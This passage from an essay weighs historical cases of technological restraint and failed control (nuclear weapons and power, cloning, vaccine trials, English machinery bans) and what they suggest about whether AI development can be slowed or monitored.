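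Finding a flaw also protects no one until the fix reaches users' computers. The attacks by Ament and colleagues relied on fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week, but GLM-5.3's fastest attack took 12 hours.

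## What the historical cases can and cannot prove

Open-weight models matched Claude Mythos Preview after only about seven months, while Japan and Germany have gone without nuclear weapons for decades. Cases this different can support almost any view of restraint. Most writers who use history this way are arguing about AI. Some list technologies that people held back, and others list controls that failed.

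### Examples of restraint

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) disputes the common belief that technology follows a path nobody can change. She lists valuable technologies that concern for safety or ethics has slowed, including nuclear energy, fracking, recreational drugs and much medical research. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

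Grace also thinks economic forces are weaker than people assume, even when nobody objects to a technology. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody made a serious attempt to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. In her view, people treat any incentive as irresistible and see no value in a delay unless it is permanent. She adds in a later post, *We can prevent progress*, that slowing a technology down a lot would usually be enough.

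The AI Impacts project on resisted temptations covers fewer cases in more depth. Jeffrey Heninger has examined geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Challenge trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, but nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines in the usual way.

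AI Impacts concludes from these studies that social norms restrain companies most when enforceable rules support them, and that scientists have the most influence while a field is young. It also concludes that regulators tend to refuse permission because the public blames them for approving something harmful but rarely for blocking something useful.

Restraint can also keep a technology expensive. A technology's cost normally falls by a constant fraction each time total production doubles, and nuclear power seems to have followed this pattern at first. From about 1970, regulation and public opposition raised the cost of each plant and reduced the number built, so the industry had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply. This complicates the claim that restraint ends when a technology becomes cheap, since successful restraint may keep it from becoming cheap.

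Matthijs Maas, a technology governance researcher, offers a much longer list in *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022). Besides abandoned nuclear weapons programmes, it includes weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, a Soviet forerunner of the internet and a proposed bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Maas writes that cost, political instability and quarrels between officials stopped many projects, and that only "a few cases" seem to reflect real concern about risks, treaties, reputation or public pressure. He still thinks the record is better than rational self-interest would predict.

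The journalist Garrison Lovely applies the argument to AI. According to Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), he takes the prospect of human obsolescence seriously, but his book *Obsolete* disputes the belief that nobody can stop the companies racing to bring it about.

### Examples of failed control

The founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, take the opposite view in *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025). They argue that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides, and they point to inventions that several people made independently. Charles Hall and Paul Héroult both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day in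 1876.

These coincidences show that when many people are trying to invent something, one person's absence makes little difference. They are weaker evidence about restraint, because nobody had asked Hall and Héroult not to work on aluminium.

The Mechanize essay has a better argument about substitutes. Countries can easily restrict nuclear power because coal and gas also produce electricity. Nuclear weapons have no substitute, and many countries built them. Mechanize's founders accept that human cloning looks like a real exception, but say it would take decades or centuries to give a country an advantage. They conclude that people may delay a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages but can't forgo it.

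Two of the founders, Erdil and Besiroglu, had earlier made a more cautious case in *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023). They recall that England banned the export of industrial machinery and the emigration of skilled workers. Between the 1780s and the 1840s people smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints anyway, and England eventually repealed the bans. They expect the gains from AI to be far larger, so they think regulation is unlikely to prevent a great acceleration in economic growth. They don't rule out that it could, and they accept that there are few historical examples of technologies that could raise output tenfold.

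However, England was using the machines at home and withheld them from other countries to keep the profits, not on ethical grounds. The foreign manufacturers who wanted the machines had no ethical objections to overcome. The episode is good evidence that a profitable monopoly is hard to keep.

Both sides can also cite the same history. Grace calls nuclear non-proliferation an impressive feat of coordination, while Erdil and Besiroglu say that arms control "hasn't stopped nuclear proliferation". Both have a point, because nine nuclear states are a failure if a single user is enough to cause disaster, but a success compared with the forecasts of the 1960s.

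In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago objects that nobody can test Mechanize's position, because its defenders can explain any outcome by deciding afterward whether the technology's advantage was large enough for it to spread. He also argues that people can create substitutes. Governments and investors supported renewable energy for years before it could compete with fossil fuels. If they can do the same elsewhere, a technology that has no substitute today may have one later, which would make restraint easier.

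### Inventing and copying

Heninger's position lies between these two. In AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, he argues that regulation can prevent invention much more easily than copying. Most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, which have the necessary skills, money and customers. If regulation destroys such a cluster, another country usually doesn't replace it. American rules on nuclear power seem to have slowed research everywhere, and countries that build reactors today still use designs from before 1970. Once a technology exists, though, other countries can copy the design and see what it is good for.

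The claim that withheld technologies spread once they become cheap and reliable is mostly about copying, the stage at which Heninger expects restraint to be weakest. Face search fits his view, since Clearview AI could build on published research. Nuclear weapons fit it less well, because nobody prevented their invention, yet most states that could build them have not. Heninger calls the nuclear evidence mixed.

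He finds that most global pauses in the historical record have lasted about 50 years. That is useful evidence about whether a pause could last a century, but little evidence about whether one could last a thousand years.

The two sides therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Mechanize's founders accept that delay is possible, and delay is most of what Grace wants. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, similarly defines "capability restraint" as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it, which doesn't require giving up a technology forever. The two sides still disagree about how long restraint can last when the gains from ending it are large.

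### Why lists of cases mislead

Most lists of restraint consist of technologies that people are still withholding. Suppose people begin withholding 100 technologies in the same year, and restraint on each has a 5% chance of ending each year. After 50 years, about eight (100 × 0.95⁵⁰) would still be unused. A writer could truthfully list those eight as technologies that humanity had resisted for half a century, although the other 92 had spread. Grace, Maas and Heninger don't list heart transplants or IVF, which people once resisted and now take for granted.

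Lists of failed attempts to control technologies have the opposite fault. The printing press and strong encryption, two of Mechanize's other examples, are well known partly because the attempts to control them failed.

Maas points out a bias that could make successful restraint look rarer than it was. Weapons that were built are easy to find in the historical record, but a project that a committee rejected in its first year may leave a single memo or nothing at all. Historians may also assume that an abandoned project could never have worked. Some of the missing projects really were hopeless, though, and nobody can count them, so we can't tell whether this bias outweighs the other one.

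Many supposed cases of restraint may have been just bad investments. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to American buyers who thought petrol cars more masculine and wanted to go touring. A simpler explanation is that batteries stored too little energy to compete until lithium-ion cells improved. The two explanations are hard to separate, because electric cars seemed feminine partly because they made shorter journeys. Under either explanation, nobody held back electric cars for safety or ethical reasons.

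AI Impacts estimates how much value people gave up, but this only partly solves this problem, because a benefit to the whole world gives a company a financial incentive only if the company can collect some of it. Earlier covid vaccines would have saved many lives, but it isn't clear that Pfizer or Moderna would have earned much more by selling theirs two months sooner.

Secret use can also look like restraint. The Soviet Union continued to develop biological weapons after signing treaties against them. South Africa's bombs and Clearview's database were also secret at first, so a count based on public records at the time would have missed them.

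Some cases are too recent to show much. If an event is equally likely every year, 30 years without it are compatible, at the usual 95% standard, with a yearly chance as high as 9.5%. About 30 years have passed since Dolly the sheep, but even those years don't count as a test, because cloning is still too unreliable in primates.

Mechanize's founders can therefore fairly dismiss human cloning as a counterexample for now, but nobody can test a forecast that has no date. In *The myth of technological inevitability*, Karpf quotes two forecasts about cloning. The physicist Richard Seed wrote that cloning was inevitable and that someone else would do it if he didn't. According to a magazine cover of February 2001, somebody would clone a human within 12 months. The magazine's forecast had failed a year later, but waiting can never refute Seed's because he gave no date.

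Counting countries separately can make the evidence look stronger than it is. If American protection explains why Germany, Japan and South Korea have no nuclear weapons, the three countries are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

### What a fair sample would need

A fair sample would select technologies by how people judged them before anyone knew whether they would spread. A researcher could, for example, list every technology that in 1970 scientists considered feasible and ethics committees, legislators or newspapers found troubling. The researcher would then follow each one for 50 years, whether it spread, disappeared or remained unused.

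Someone would need to estimate the gains, costs and failure rates for each actor able to use a technology, without knowing whether that actor used it. That would answer much of Drago's objection, because nobody could decide afterwards that an unused technology had never offered a decisive advantage. A technology that became cheap and reliable only ten years ago could stay in the sample and count as ten years of evidence. Political scientists already treat countries this way in hazard models of nuclear proliferation.

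The sample would also need a comparison group of technologies that nobody opposed. Penicillin went 11 years without a serious attempt to develop it, even though it raised no moral controversy. An equally long delay for a controversial drug would not by itself show that the controversy caused the delay. Grace's example supports her view that economic forces are weak, but it also makes slow adoption weaker evidence of restraint.

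The AI Impacts project is not a fair sample, because it selects cases in which somebody held back or hesitated. Its cases can show how restraint works, but not how often it succeeds. The eight technologies, from heart transplants to AI models, are not a fair sample either, because each is well known for the argument it caused.

Such cases can still disprove a claim that something always happens. Nuclear weapons come close to disproving the claim about richer holdouts, though a defender can reply that holdouts still faced heavy penalties, such as sanctions and lost alliances. A single case can also show that a particular kind of pressure exists, as Google's release of Bard did for competitive pressure. But counting these cases cannot give the probability that the next withheld technology will spread.

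### Using the cases to predict AI

Even a fair sample would consist mostly of technologies unlike AI. Researchers have most closely examined the comparison with nuclear technology. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Sophia Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it and finds that many of their uses of the comparison don't require the two technologies to be alike. Some authors borrow concepts such as deterrence. Others cite proposals from the 1940s to show that governments can at least discuss bold ideas.

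The failed Baruch Plan would have put dangerous nuclear work under an international organisation, but the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. A plan to restrain AI that locked in one country's lead might meet the same response. Soviet spies also got into the Manhattan Project, and one of the reviewed studies concludes from this that secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind.

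Hatz also reports the limits of such reasoning. The nuclear age happened only once, so nobody can test how different decisions would have turned out. AI differs from nuclear weapons because it is software, private companies lead its development, and no event like the bombing of Hiroshima has produced worldwide agreement about its danger.

In *The Closing Window* (2026), Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute asks how governments could become unable to restrain AI even if they wanted to. (He is not the Matthew Barnett who co-founded Mechanize.) He considers a system in which states would ban training runs above a certain amount of computing and move AI chips into monitored data centres. He describes 15 developments that could undermine this system and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model.

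Training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few are enough to run it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. South Africa could give up its nuclear weapons by dismantling all six bombs, but a government that gave up an AI model could not easily convince its rivals that no copies remained.

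Better methods would also reduce the number of chips that training requires. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. Even at the lowest rate, a training run that needs 100,000 chips now would need about 400 of the same chips in five years (100,000 / 3⁵), which would be much harder for inspectors to detect. Barnett would therefore restrict some research as well as large training runs.

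Researchers disagree about how long such restrictions could last. Erdil and Besiroglu note that a human brain runs on little energy and data, so in principle a machine could too, and enforcement might eventually require surveillance on an unprecedented scale. Heninger expects methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, because money and talented people would move to other industries. He also notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, which would make rules easier to enforce.

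Each precedent differs from AI in some way that matters to the lesson people draw from it.

| Precedent | Lesson for AI | Where the comparison breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | States can limit a technology's spread by controlling scarce materials | People can copy a published model, and chips are harder to detect than radioactive material |
| Nuclear power | Safety rules can make a technology uneconomic for decades | Other fuels can replace it, and a reactor is easier to recognise than a forbidden training run |
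| Geoengineering | Scientists can discourage research at an early stage | AI is an established field in which many people have invested their careers |
| Drug regulation | A regulator can slow a rich industry | Drug companies can sell little without approval, while AI developers can work in countries with looser rules |
| Human cloning | Countries can leave a technology alone without a binding treaty | Cloning would bring a country little advantage for decades, while AI already earns money |
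| English machinery | Large gains defeat controls | England was protecting a monopoly, while governments restraining AI might share a fear of it |

A commenter on *We can prevent progress* argued that no technology on Grace's list combines three features of AI: a danger that is hard to show to the public, large economic costs from stopping, and a need for fast worldwide coordination. Another replied that nobody proposes to take away today's language models. On this view, restraint would mainly mean giving up gains that people had not yet received, which societies have often done.

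AI Impacts raises another problem with using nuclear power as a precedent. The risks of nuclear power grow roughly with the number of plants, so rules that prevent most construction also prevent most of the danger. But if one AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that stopped all but a few developers might not be enough.
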